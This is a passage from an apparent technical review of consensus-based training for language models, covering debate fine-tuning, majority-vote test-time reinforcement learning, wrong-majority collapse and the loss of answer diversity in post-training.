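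A single model did best at first, because it had all the data, but then deteriorated quickly. Training with sixteen models began poorly but improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, perplexity was lowest with four models for both OPT and GPT-2. With larger models of about 350 million parameters, the best number rose to sixteen. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round reduced the deterioration but hardly changed the best number of models.

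Hodel and West found that having more models, each with different initial data, protects quality. This doesn't show that pooled training preserves diversity, because they deliberately set diversity and measured performance. Their measure of diversity is the effective number of models, which equals the actual number when all have equal weight, so it would still be sixteen if the sixteen models had become identical.

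In an appendix, Hodel and West come closer to measuring variety. For each group, they plotted the perplexities that all its models assigned to individual passages. Larger groups had a wider spread, but in every group the spread narrowed between the first round and the last. This suggests that the models' predictions became more uniform, even with sixteen models. The evidence is indirect, though, because the plot mixes differences between passages with differences between models.

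How the models differ matters as well as how many there are. In further tests, a pair of one OPT and one GPT-2 model did better than two models of the same kind. Adding a second identical model with the same full dataset didn't prevent the decline. Hodel and West suggest that text from another model helps when it contains something the learner doesn't already represent. If so, the benefit should fade as the models converge, and a reward for agreement might make it fade sooner. Their experiment had no such reward, so it can't confirm this.

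### Training on a panel's scores

The last arrangement uses scores instead of votes. *Improving Large Vision and Language Models* (Hernandez, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of three models that answer questions about images. The three shared an image-processing component and the same image training, but each had a different language model: Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B or Llama3-8B.

Each of the three models wrote 15 answers to a question, then marked all 45 answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The training program averaged the marks, kept questions whose best answer scored at least 0.85 out of 1, and paired the best answer with the worst. All three models then did preference training on these pairs. Hernandez and colleagues ran three rounds, with roughly 300,000 pairs in each. Average scores over fifteen benchmarks rose from 47.7 to 56.4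 for the Mistral version, from 48.0 to 56.7 for the Vicuna version, and from 48.7 to 58.2 for the Llama version.

Marking answers pushes the models toward agreement less than voting does, since two quite different answers can both score well. But this training is more likely than RLCCF to make the models alike in another respect, because all three learn to prefer the same written response, whereas RLCCF gives them a shared final answer but lets each reach it with its own reasoning. The training method, SimPO, is related to DPO but doesn't compare the model with its starting version, so it also lacks the usual restraint on drifting away from that version.

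Benchmark scores from Hernandez and colleagues show the three models' abilities converging, but the researchers didn't measure how varied the answers were, either within a model or between models. The gap between the best and worst model narrowed on eleven of the fifteen benchmarks, and the average gap fell from 5.3 points to 3.1. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the scores went from 58.0, 66.8 and 71.2 to 86.9, 86.4 and 88.4. Hernandez and colleagues wanted the models to learn abilities from one another, and in a separate test, a fourth model with almost no ability to read text in images learned to do so from the others.

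Much of this convergence therefore comes from weaker models catching up, which removes errors. But models with similar scores can still give different answers. Three models that each get 87% of ScienceQA right could miss largely different questions, or they could miss the same ones, in which case a vote among them would be no better than any one of them.

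## Copies of one model trained on the results of their debates

Two research groups had copies of one model debate, treated the majority answer as correct and trained the copies on the results, but they report different effects on variety. Samanta and colleagues found that agreement rose sharply with their method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA). Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, found that their copies stayed about as varied over five rounds of training while accuracy kept rising. A likely explanation is the training data, since copies of one model become different models only if they train on different data. In MACA's most successful versions, the copies train on responses pooled from all of them, while in *Multiagent Finetuning* each copy trains only on its own.

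### Debate narrows the answers before any training

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) measured agreement among debating copies, without training them, on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems. At temperature 0.4, agreement rose from 58.4% in the first round to 83.5% in the third. At temperature 0.7, the copies started out more varied, with 49.5% agreement, but ended at 82.5%, so debate removed nearly all of the extra variety. Debate did not improve the answers either. Debating copies scored 59.3%, and copies that revised their own work without reading another copy's scored 60.7%.

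*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) examined groups of three that began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous. In 73–83% of these cases, depending on the model, the group settled on the initial majority's answer. A debate's pseudo-label is therefore often the same as the one a majority vote on the initial answers would have produced.

Each copy writes its first-round response before reading the others' responses, which probably influence the text of its final-round response. MACA trains on final-round responses, and Multiagent Finetuning trains some of its models on first-round ones.

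### What MACA did to accuracy and agreement

Samanta and colleagues used four small models, with two to eight billion parameters, and trained each on 1,500 questions from one of three sets: MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (grade-school word problems) or MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics). To save computation, they limited every response to 256 tokens, or about 190 words. Besides supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO, they tried KTO, which is similar to DPO but needs only a good or bad label for each response instead of a matched pair.

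Preference training worked best on most tests. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after DPO, for single answers and for the majority vote at the end of a debate.

| | MATH, single answer | MATH, debate vote | GSM8K, single answer | GSM8K, debate vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B | 7.7 → 23.5 | 32.4 → 42.6 | 23.0 → 43.9 | 49.6 → 58.5 |
| Llama-3B | 27.9 → 40.7 | 37.8 → 51.9 | 57.3 → 65.0 | 65.6 → 71.7 |
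| Phi-4B | 34.6 → 34.6 | 44.4 → 46.7 | 67.3 → 76.9 | 79.6 → 84.7 |
| Llama-8B | 22.9 → 46.0 | 32.8 → 59.7 | 57.9 → 77.4 | 74.0 → 81.9 |

Fine-tuning on the majority's responses alone helped little, and it cut Llama-8B's single-answer accuracy on GSM8K from 57.9% to 42.1%. Much of the useful training signal therefore seems to come from the dissenting responses. Samanta and colleagues observed that during training the probability of dissenting responses fell steeply, while that of majority responses stayed level or rose slightly.

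This helped because dissenters were usually wrong. In a sample of 2,226 responses, 68.0% of majority responses were correct, compared with 28.1% of minority responses. Almost a third of the preferred responses were wrong, but replacing the debate labels with an answer key made little difference to DPO. Llama-8B reached 45.1% on MATH with the answer key and 46.4% with the debate labels.

Agreement rose along with accuracy. Qwen-2B's self-consistency on GSM8K rose from 26.4% to 54.0%, the largest gain. When three copies of it debated, the share of debates that ended unanimously rose from 13.4% to 43.4%, and the share in which no two copies agreed fell from 45.6% to 19.8%.

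The published accuracies also suggest convergence. In a set of runs covering the four models on MATH and GSM8K, the final-round vote was on average 13.0 points more accurate than the average copy before training, but only 4.0 points more accurate afterwards.

Yet pass@20 on MATH rose by 22.4 points, when a loss of variety should have lowered it or limited its rise. The 256-token limit may explain some of this gain, so the rise alone doesn't show that consensus training widened the range of problems the model can solve.

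### How much of this is finishing in time?

A response that runs into the limit usually has no final answer to extract. It counts as wrong, and also as disagreeing with every other response. The untrained models ran into this constantly. Qwen-2B hit the limit on 82.8% of its MATH responses. It also scored 3.8% on CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, where random guessing would get 20%. (Many of those failures were correct answers in the wrong format.)

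MACA trains models to finish their responses. An unfinished response can't support the majority answer, so MACA counts it as dissenting and trains the model to avoid writing like that. The share of unparseable responses in Qwen-2B's GSM8K debates fell from 13.8% to 0.6% after training (an appendix gives the starting figure as 11%). Even with no length limit, the models' responses were 22–36% shorter than before training.

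The drop in unfinished, unparseable responses can't explain most of the rise in unanimous debates. Suppose each copy's response had an independent 13.8% chance of being unparseable before training. All three responses would then be parseable in 64% of debates before training, compared with 98% after it. Among those debates, unanimity would have risen from about 21% to 44%, so the drop in unparseable responses would account for roughly a quarter of the overall rise.

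Samanta and colleagues tested self-consistency directly by sampling from models trained under the 256-token limit while allowing responses of up to 2,048 tokens. No response reached the higher limit. The table gives self-consistency before and after training, in percent.

| | With the 256-token limit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 26.4 → 54.0 | 50.6 → 73.5 |
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 12.0 → 27.8 | 42.8 → 49.7 |
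| Llama-3B, MathQA | 31.2 → 49.4 | 49.8 → 67.3 |

Letting the untrained Qwen-2B finish its GSM8K answers raised its self-consistency almost as much as training did, but training then added another 22.9 points. Most of the gain from training also remained on MathQA, and it shrank by more than half only on MATH. So MACA made these models about 7 to 23 points more self-consistent when they had room to finish. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amounts (from 48.9% to 71.3% on GSM8K, for example), which suggests that the new agreement was mostly on correct answers.

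The cause of the accuracy gains is less clear. Samanta and colleagues attribute 69–100% of the gains to better reasoning, and none of Qwen-2B's gain on MATH to finishing its answers more often. Another of their tests makes the Qwen-2B claim hard to believe. Raising the response limit from 256 to 512 tokens took the untrained Qwen-2B from 10.4% to 32.8% on MATH, while training at the 256-token limit took it only to 22.6%.

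With 512 tokens, training on all three sets still raised Qwen-2B's scores by 15.6 points on MATH and 24.6 on GSM8K, so that model clearly learned more than to give shorter answers. The evidence is weaker for Llama-3B, whose gain from the same training shrank from 21.2 points to 6.4 on MATH and from 10.8 to −0.2 on GSM8K, although it kept about half of its gain on MathQA.

Pass@20 is especially sensitive to the limit. If a model solves a problem in half of its attempts when it has room to finish, but only 2% of attempts finish within the limit, each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the chance of at least one success in twenty is 18%. If training raises the share that finish to 20% and changes nothing else, that chance becomes 88%. A rise of 22.4 points could therefore come from shorter answers, better reasoning, or both. Samanta and colleagues report pass@20 only for their standard runs,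 so their results don't rule out a loss of variety masked by shorter answers.

### Does repeating the training help?

Samanta and colleagues' main results come from a single cycle of debate and training. When they repeated the cycle, most accuracies rose by one to three points each time, though some fell. Llama-8B's debate vote on GSM8K rose from 82.8% after the first cycle to 85.6% after the third, while Llama-3B's on MATH fell from 55.0% to 53.6%. The vote's average lead over the individual copies stayed at about four points. Most of the convergence happened in the first cycle, with no collapse in later ones.

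*Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) also found that most of the benefit comes early. It used GRPO to train a single model on the answers that a group of debaters had agreed on. The first round raised accuracy on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, by 8.92 points on average, nearly all of the available gain. Models with fewer than three billion parameters lost accuracy after a second round.

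Srivastava and colleagues trace that decline to something closer to too much variety than too little. It coincided with erratic sampling and large drift from the starting model. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.3, which makes samples less varied, cut the drift by a third and recovered up to 76% of the lost performance.

### Copies that train only on their own answers

Multiagent Finetuning starts with six copies of one model. Three are generators, which write the first answers, and three are critics, which read a summary of the other answers and write revised ones. The majority answer among the critics becomes the pseudo-label.

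Suppose three generators are asked how many divisors 196 has and answer 9, 9 and 10, and after the debate all three critics answer 9. The first two generators each add their first-round response to their own training set. The third adds nothing, because its answer didn't match the critics' answer. Each critic whose final answer matches keeps the whole exchange from its place in the debate. The third critic's exchange began with 10 and ended with 9, so it goes into a set of corrections. The other two go into a set of answers that were rightly left unchanged. Each critic trains on a fixed mixture of the two sets.

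Each of the six models is then fine-tuned with supervised learning on its own data, and the cycle repeats with the updated models. No copy trains on a response from another seat, although critics see the others' views in the summary. As in MACA, the majority answer is used to filter each copy's training data.

Subramaniam and colleagues trained models on 500 problems from the three easiest of MATH's five difficulty levels and tested them on another 500. Before this training, Phi-3, which has four billion parameters, scored 45.6% alone and 53.4% when three copies debated. The group scored 58.8% after one round of training and 66.0% after five. A group of Mistral models, with seven billion parameters each, scored 22.5% after one round and 28.2% after five. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the individual steps are uncertain, but the overall rise is probably real.

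As a comparison, Subramaniam and colleagues trained one model on all the responses that matched the majority, then had copies of it debate. Its accuracy peaked after the first round and then fell. They attribute the drop to fixation on a small range of responses, and note that the responses a debate ends with are often already similar in style and method.

### How they measured variety

They used four measures, all on MATH. Each captures something slightly different:

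- **Disagreement** is the share of copies whose final answer differs from the majority's. It stayed steady under separate training and fell for the single model.
- **Embedding dissimilarity** compares the texts of final-round responses, but only those that match the majority answer. It therefore picks up different ways of reaching the same answer. It too held steady under separate training and dropped for the single model.
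- **Negative log-likelihood** is how improbable one critic finds the responses of the others. It rose over the five rounds.
- **KL divergence** compares the probabilities that an outside model, Gemma-2, assigns to different copies' responses. It stayed higher than for the single model.

The results for disagreement are the most convincing, partly because the comparison was biased against separate training. Subramaniam and colleagues took three answers to each problem from the single model without a debate, but used answers from the end of a debate for the separately trained copies. Debate normally makes copies agree, so one would expect the separately trained copies to look less varied.

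The log-likelihood result is harder to interpret. A model usually assigns high probability to text like its own, so copies of a single model score low on this measure almost by construction. Among different models, the score rises when they become more different from one another, but also when each one's output becomes more erratic. Rising accuracy makes erratic output a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

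All four measures compare one copy with another, so they show that the group stayed varied but not that each copy did. Twenty answers sampled from one generator after five rounds might well be more alike than twenty from the original model.

### What separate data can do

A group of copies can still give varied responses even if each copy's own responses become less varied. But training every copy on the same pooled responses can make the whole group less varied. Suppose each copy factorises half the time and lists pairs the other half, and both methods usually lead to the majority answer. If factorising happens to do slightly better in one batch, all the copies shift towards it, and such shifts can build up. If the copies end up factorising 90% of the time, responses from two copies will use different methods only 18% of the time, down from 50%.

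If each copy trains on its own responses, chance can push the copies in different directions. One might end up factorising in 90% of its responses and another in 10%. Each is exactly as narrow as the pooled copies, but a response from one and a response from the other use different methods 82% of the time.

Subramaniam and colleagues make a similar argument with a small mathematical model. Each copy has a skill score for each of three topics, and the scores add up to 1. In every round, a copy's skill s in a topic becomes s(1 + s), because it trains on what it already gets right, and the three scores are then rescaled to add up to 1. A copy that starts at 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32 reaches about 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29 after five rounds, and in the long run it specialises completely. Because different copies get ahead in different topics by chance, the group becomes a mix of specialists.

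The mathematical model assumes that the copies start with no shared preference, but real copies do share preferences. If the original language model is somewhat better at algebra than at geometry, every copy starts with that advantage, and the formula predicts that they all become algebra specialists. Separate data keeps the copies different only to the extent that chance, or something else, outweighs what they have in common.

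In Multiagent Finetuning, the other factor may be the division into roles. Subramaniam and colleagues tested a version without trained critics, in which three generators trained on their own responses. After one round, this version was no more accurate on MATH than the single model trained on pooled data, for any of the four models they tried. With GPT-3.5 it was clearly less accurate, at 50.8% against 56.8%. Adding critics brought GPT-3.5 to 60.6%. The single model's accuracy declined only in later rounds, so separate data might still have helped over all five. But this comparison doesn't support the idea that separate data is enough by itself.

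Experiments that reward correct answers instead of agreement also suggest that roles matter. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared models that use one set of weights for every role with models that have separate weights for each. Separate weights learned faster and usually reached a higher peak. But much of that advantage came from how training averaged the loss over outputs of different lengths. After correcting for this, shared weights learned as fast and peaked as high.

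Only one of their arrangements, a generator and an evaluator with separate weights, beat a single model that had trained alone and then filled every role. The evaluator had learned to send back unfinished attempts, and the generator had learned to complete them. An arrangement of three parallel voters and a model that combined their answers did no better than the single model. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) found a similar pattern for a model that searches for information and one that writes the answer. Shared weights did slightly better at first, but separate weights overtook them as the two roles became more specialised.

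Pooled data doesn't always reduce variety, either. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a single model both to solve problems and to judge between two of its own solutions, typically ones with its most common and second most common answers. The rewards were based on an answer key. Compared with ordinary training on the same key, this widened the majority vote's lead over the average answer from 5.3 points to 8.7 for an eight-billion-parameter model, and from 5.1 to 7.8 for a model half that size. The lead hardly changed for a three-billion-parameter model. This method trained models to evaluate dissenting answers, whereas MACA trained them to avoid such answers.

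### Why the two studies can't settle it

MACA and Multiagent Finetuning differ in much more than who trains on whose responses.

| | Samanta and colleagues | Subramaniam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data for each copy | Pooled across copies, for DPO and KTO | Its own responses |
| Stage of the debate | Final round | First round for generators, whole exchange for critics |
| Roles | The same for every copy | Generators and critics |
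| Use of dissent | Training lowers its probability | Training mostly leaves it out |
| Training cycles | One, with extra runs of up to three | One, with extra runs of five |
| Main evidence on variety | Whether final answers match | Matching answers, and differences between texts |

How training uses dissenting responses may matter as much as whether responses are pooled across copies. DPO and KTO make responses that disagree with the majority less likely, while supervised fine-tuning on filtered data only leaves them out. MACA's supervised version trained each copy only on its own majority responses, much as Multiagent Finetuning does for generators, and it changed accuracy very little. If the models barely changed, they had little opportunity to lose variety.

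The initial levels of agreement also differ. Qwen-2B's copies rarely agreed before training, partly because they often failed to finish, so their agreement had a lot of room to rise. Some of the apparent conflict comes from the measures, since MACA's self-consistency is based only on final answers, while embedding dissimilarity among matching responses reflects only how the copies reached them.

The comparison within Multiagent Finetuning has fewer confounds than the one between the studies, but it also changes several things at once. The single model trained on pooled responses, had no separate critic, and debated identical copies of itself. Running MACA twice with the same debates and the same DPO objective could isolate the effect of pooling, if every copy trained on the pooled pairs in one run and only on pairs from its own responses in the other. Each copy would have to debate a question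 several times to produce pairs of its own, since a single debate gives it only one final response.

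## When the majority is wrong: training on unchecked votes

Consensus training does not check whether the majority answer is true, whether the label comes from a debate or a simple vote. The best evidence on what happens when the label is wrong comes from test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *TTRL* (2025). A single model trains on its own majority votes, using the same questions it will face in the test but without the correct answers. Typically, the model answers each question 64 times, all 64 answers count in the vote, and GRPO updates the model on 32 of them.

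### Why it often works

TTRL can raise accuracy a lot. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500 and from 28.6% to 48.9% on AMC.

The main reason is that a vote is usually more accurate than a single answer. If a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and its other answers are all different, the right answer wins almost every vote, and training makes the model give it nearly every time. So TTRL mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 raised the same model's MATH-500 score to 65.5%, and a model can hardly learn that much new mathematics from 30 problems.

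Training can also work when many labels are wrong, because of an effect known as a "lucky hit", in which a wrong answer correctly earns zero because it doesn't match the wrong label. Suppose that 8 of 32 answers are identical and wrong, 4 are right and the other 20 are wrong in different ways. The label is wrong, but those 20 answers still earn zero, so 20 of the 32 rewards are correct. This only works if the wrong answers differ from one another. In an example from *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), 18 of 32 answers are identical and wrong, 10 are right and 4 are wrong in other ways, so only those 4 earn the correct reward.

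In both examples every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer, so a high share of correct rewards doesn't mean the model is learning the right answer. GRPO also gives each rewarded answer a higher score when few answers earn a reward. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives that score as √((1 − f)/f), where f is the share of answers that earn a reward. The score is 1.73 for each of the 8 rewarded answers in the first example and 0.88 for each of the 18 in the second, so the total push towards the wrong label is nearly as strong in the first (13.9) as in the second (15.9). A lucky hit therefore doesn't teach the model the right answer to that question. At most, penalising the 20 scattered errors discourages habits that cause mistakes elsewhere.

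Shen and colleagues audited the rewards in real training runs. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on MATH-500 problems, about 94% of rewards were correct at both the start and the end, and by the end 82% of the errors were rewards given to wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B did worse, as the audit's counts imply that wrong answers received 29% of its positive rewards on MATH-500 and 48% on the 2023 AMC problems.

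### How a wrong majority takes over

In the example with 18 wrong answers, 10 right ones and 4 others, if each update multiplies the odds of the label by 1.5, five updates raise the wrong answer's share from 56% to 91% and lower the right answer's from 31% to 7%. After ten updates, the right answer's share is just under 1%, and a batch of 32 samples has a 74% chance of not containing it. Once all the samples agree, there are no differences in reward for GRPO to use, so training on that question can no longer bring the right answer back.

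Drawing more samples doesn't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this cause of wrong labels from bad luck in sampling, which more samples do fix. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. The right answer wins the majority vote 21% of the time with 15 samples, but only about 5% of the time with 65.

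Wang and colleagues also recorded a complete collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Almost all the labels were wrong from the start. The modal share (self-consistency averaged over the problems) rose steadily towards 1, while accuracy fell to zero. All four label-free methods they tried on this model and benchmark collapsed, including their own, which makes more cautious updates when the vote is close. The experiment shows that agreement can grow even when the answers are wrong. But the model's accuracy was only 0.8% before training, so the result doesn't show that such training ruins a capable model.

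TTRL cut the same model's accuracy far more on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, from 39.5% to 10.9%. Wang and colleagues' more cautious method raised accuracy to 45.3%, which suggests that unstable training, as well as wrong majorities, caused the fall.

### The correct-answer extinction window

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained three models with TTRL on four mathematics benchmarks and tracked the vote on every problem. The right answer often won early votes even on problems that the models ended up getting wrong. On such problems in MATH-500, the right answer from Llama-3.2-3B won the vote about 58% of the time at first and almost never by the final third of training. The "extinction window", the early period in which the right answer still has enough votes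 to compete, lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and closed sooner on the harder AIME problems.

One warning sign is a collapse in the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. Researchers can calculate it without an answer key. The rate peaks while samples are split between answers and collapses once one answer dominates, before accuracy visibly drops. For Llama on MATH-500, presumably on the problems that went wrong, the right answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after it collapsed. But the flip rate also falls when a model settles on a right answer, so a low value is ambiguous.

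Lin and colleagues classed 21.6% of problems as "degraded" and only 0.7% as "learned", but their definitions exaggerate the contrast. A problem counts as learned only if the share of right answers rose from under 15% to at least 50%, while a fall from 90% to 55% counts as degraded. A rise from 40% to 100% counts as neither.

The figures for Llama are also hard to reconcile. Lin and colleagues report that 53.8% of its MATH-500 problems degraded, by 63 points on average. That alone would lower average accuracy by 34 points, yet they report a rise from 43.9% to 52.1%. They argue that averages hide the damage, but a loss that large would show up in the average. Perhaps the two sets of figures come from different points in training. The order of events is more believable than the amount of damage. Far fewer problems degraded for stronger models (13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B).

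Liao and colleagues found that the share of wrong majorities rose sharply with difficulty across MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. Lin and colleagues found a similar trend in the share of problems that Llama-3.2-3B failed throughout training, which was 36.4% on MATH-500, 55.4% on AMC and 76.7% on AIME 2024. The loss of right answers was worst on MATH-500, however, because a model can only lose answers it sometimes gives, and Llama often found the right answer there but not reliably.

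### Checking the popular answer

A strong wrong majority looks the same in the vote count as a strong right one, so detecting it usually takes outside evidence. Liao and colleagues had a second model turn each solution into a short Python program that recomputes the answer. If the result matches, the solution counts for five votes instead of one. In the example with 18 wrong answers and 10 right ones, suppose 6 of the right solutions pass the check and 1 of the wrong ones passes. The right answer then gets 34 votes and the wrong one gets 22.

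With these checks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% for plain TTRL. Scores improved in all fifteen combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.6 to 5 points. On logic puzzles, plain TTRL lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training on votes checked with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%. But the checking model has to be competent. One with half a billion parameters often copied the solution's answer into its program, and average accuracy was below plain TTRL's (14.3% against 15.7%).

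Shen and colleagues instead trained a checker on a small set of questions with known answers. It examines the most common answer and, if it rejects that, the second most common. If it accepts neither, no response to that question earns a reward. On one set of 92,160 responses, the checker cut rewards for wrong answers by 73%, though it also withheld rewards from more correct ones.

This method needs some answer key, but it helps show how much wrong labels reduce variety. After Llama-3.1-8B trained on 370 MATH-500 problems, its pass@32 on those problems was 67.0% with plain votes and 85.9% with checked votes. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose plain votes were mostly right, checking made little difference (93.0% with plain votes and 91.9% with checked ones). So the loss of right answers seems to depend heavily on how often the vote is wrong.

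### Holding back while the vote is uncertain

Some wrong answers win with few votes because the other votes are scattered. Yan and colleagues reward the most common answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 points. They also penalise answers that have under 12.5% of the votes and that the model generated with above-average uncertainty, which they treat as very probably wrong. In the lucky-hit example, the wrong answer with 8 votes out of 32 would earn nothing. A wrong answer with 18 votes against 10 would still earn the full reward, so this rule offers little protection against strong wrong majorities.

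On AIME 2025, the method raised accuracy from TTRL's 2.6% to 8.4% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 16.8% to 26.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Without the penalties, the smaller model scored only 1.2%. The method can also be too strict. On Minerva, which contains physics-based problems, the smaller model scored 29.5%, below TTRL's 31.6%. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model lacked the necessary knowledge and that few of its right answers reached the threshold because they were split between different ways of writing the same quantity.

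They also tested whether training reduced the variety of answers on problems outside the training set. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's average accuracy and then its pass@16 on AIME 2025, in percent, before and after training.

| | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.2, 67.5 | 50.0, 86.4 | 21.4, 50.0 |
| TTRL | 27.3, 54.2 | 58.5, 84.8 | 23.4, 48.9 |
| With thresholds and penalties | 27.5, 60.2 | 65.1, 87.0 | 26.3, 49.3 |

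TTRL raised accuracy but lowered pass@16 on all three sets. On AMC, the number of problems the model solved at least once in sixteen attempts fell from 56 to 45 out of 83. With the thresholds and penalties, it fell only to 50, so weak labels probably caused some of the loss but not all.

Lin and colleagues' remedy, TTRL-Guard, tries to keep the extinction window open. While a question's label keeps changing, the method shrinks the rewards and gives a small one to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. If one answer later dominates a question whose answers had competed, the method skips many of the updates on that question. By their count, this cut the share of Llama's MATH-500 problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. Accuracy rose more modestly, from 52.1% with TTRL to 57.3%. The small reward can also preserve a wrong answer, because it goes to any popular minority answer.

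### Recovering a correct minority

*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) can choose an answer that lost the vote, without using any outside check. It treats the responses as a network and links two of them only if they give the same answer. The link is stronger if their reasoning uses similar wording and the model generated both with high confidence. Every response starts with equal weight. A repeated calculation then shifts weight towards responses with strong links, and the answer that ends up with the most weight becomes the label.

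Without the confidence scores, n right responses beat m wrong ones only if their links are more than (m − 1)/(n − 1) times as strong. For 8 right responses against 24 wrong ones, that factor is 23/7, or about 3.3, and similar wording is unlikely to make the links that much stronger. The required factor shrinks if the model is more confident when it is right. With the confidence gap that Mehrish and Vascon measured, it falls to about 0.95, so the minority could win with links of equal strength.

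Over 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE raised accuracy by 21.7 points on average, and plain voting raised it by 20.4. CoRE's advantage over voting was larger on the two hardest levels of MATH-500, at about 3 points on level 4 and 2 on level 5. Its largest advantage, 7.5 points on a science test, is poor evidence for the network, because weighting votes by confidence scored another 7.5 points higher than CoRE.

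CoRE is likely to fail when a model is confident in a mistake and makes it the same way every time. It also gives higher rewards to responses whose reasoning resembles that of the rest of the group. That could reduce the variety of reasoning more than a plain vote, which gives the same reward to every response that reaches the majority answer.

### Groups of different models

All of these experiments trained one model at a time. Votes pooled across several models carry the same basic risk, because they aren't checked for correctness either. As in Yang and colleagues' theory, a wrong joint vote can also harm a model that would have been right on its own.

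Strong wrong majorities may be rarer in groups that mix models, at least at first, because Qwen and Llama gave the same wrong answer less often than two samples from Qwen did. The extinction window will probably have a different length in mixed groups, because it depends on how quickly the voters come to agree.

Tool checks should transfer most easily, because a program can recompute an answer whichever model wrote it. CoRE would need changes. Its confidence scores are average log-probabilities of tokens, which different models may not assign on the same scale. It also links answers more strongly when their reasoning is similar, which could be counterproductive, because two unrelated models reaching the same answer by different routes is usually better evidence than both making the same argument in the same words.

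## How much diversity ordinary preference and reasoning training removes

Training on unchecked votes can make a model's answers less varied, but so can training with an answer key or on people's preferences. TTRL cut the number of AMC problems that Qwen2.5-3B could solve in sixteen attempts from 56 to 45, but some of that loss might have happened with correct labels too. Any claim about consensus training therefore needs to be compared with the large loss of diversity that ordinary post-training causes.

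Studies from 2024 reported that preference training makes a model's output less varied than its base model's. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) credits this finding to Kirk and colleagues and to Padmakumar and He. Newer studies examine which stage of training causes the loss and whether the lost answers were worth keeping.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

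The developers of Olmo 3 released its weights after each stage of post-training, so outsiders can see which stages reduce diversity. Karouzos and colleagues tested thirteen seven-billion-parameter versions on fifteen tasks, including arithmetic, programming, summaries, stories and contested topics. Each version answered every prompt sixteen times at the same temperature, and the main measure of diversity was mean embedding distance.

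All the versions descend from one base model, along three lines:

- Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. In supervised fine-tuning they learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and then RLVR followed.
- Instruct models answer directly. Their supervised stage started from the fine-tuned Think model and used about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including three generations of GPT. DPO and RLVR followed here too.
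- RL-Zero models skipped the first two stages. The developers applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or general tasks.

The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the fifteen tasks.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
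| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct both retain just over a third of the base model's diversity. By the Vendi score, sixteen answers to a typical prompt were equivalent to about 3.4 completely different answers for the base model and about 1.8 after training.

Wording often became more varied even as meaning became less so. Karouzos and colleagues also counted the distinct short word sequences in a set of answers, relative to the number expected for its length. For stories, this score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A study that counted only words would therefore have reported a gain in diversity. Two stories can share few words but have the same plot. For example, a brass key might scrape in the lock of a grandfather's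 desk in one, and an old key might open a dead uncle's bureau in the other. Base models tend to repeat phrases, which may explain part of the low starting score.

The 93% for RL-Zero is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm, because most of these models improved very little, and a model that barely changes will keep most of its variety. The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K word problems on the first attempt. The six RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61%, and the final Think model solved 93%.

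One RL-Zero model, trained longer on code, is a better test. It solved 67% of the HumanEval programming problems, while the base model solved about 2%. Its correct programs were almost as varied in structure as the base model's (0.58 against 0.59, on a scale from 0 to 1), although the base model had few correct programs to compare.

*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports that GRPO reduced the embedding diversity of a small Qwen2.5 model's correct answers by between 27% and 50% on each of the six mathematics benchmarks tested. So reinforcement learning can considerably narrow the range of a model's correct answers, even without an earlier DPO stage in the same experiment.

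### Is it the method or the data?

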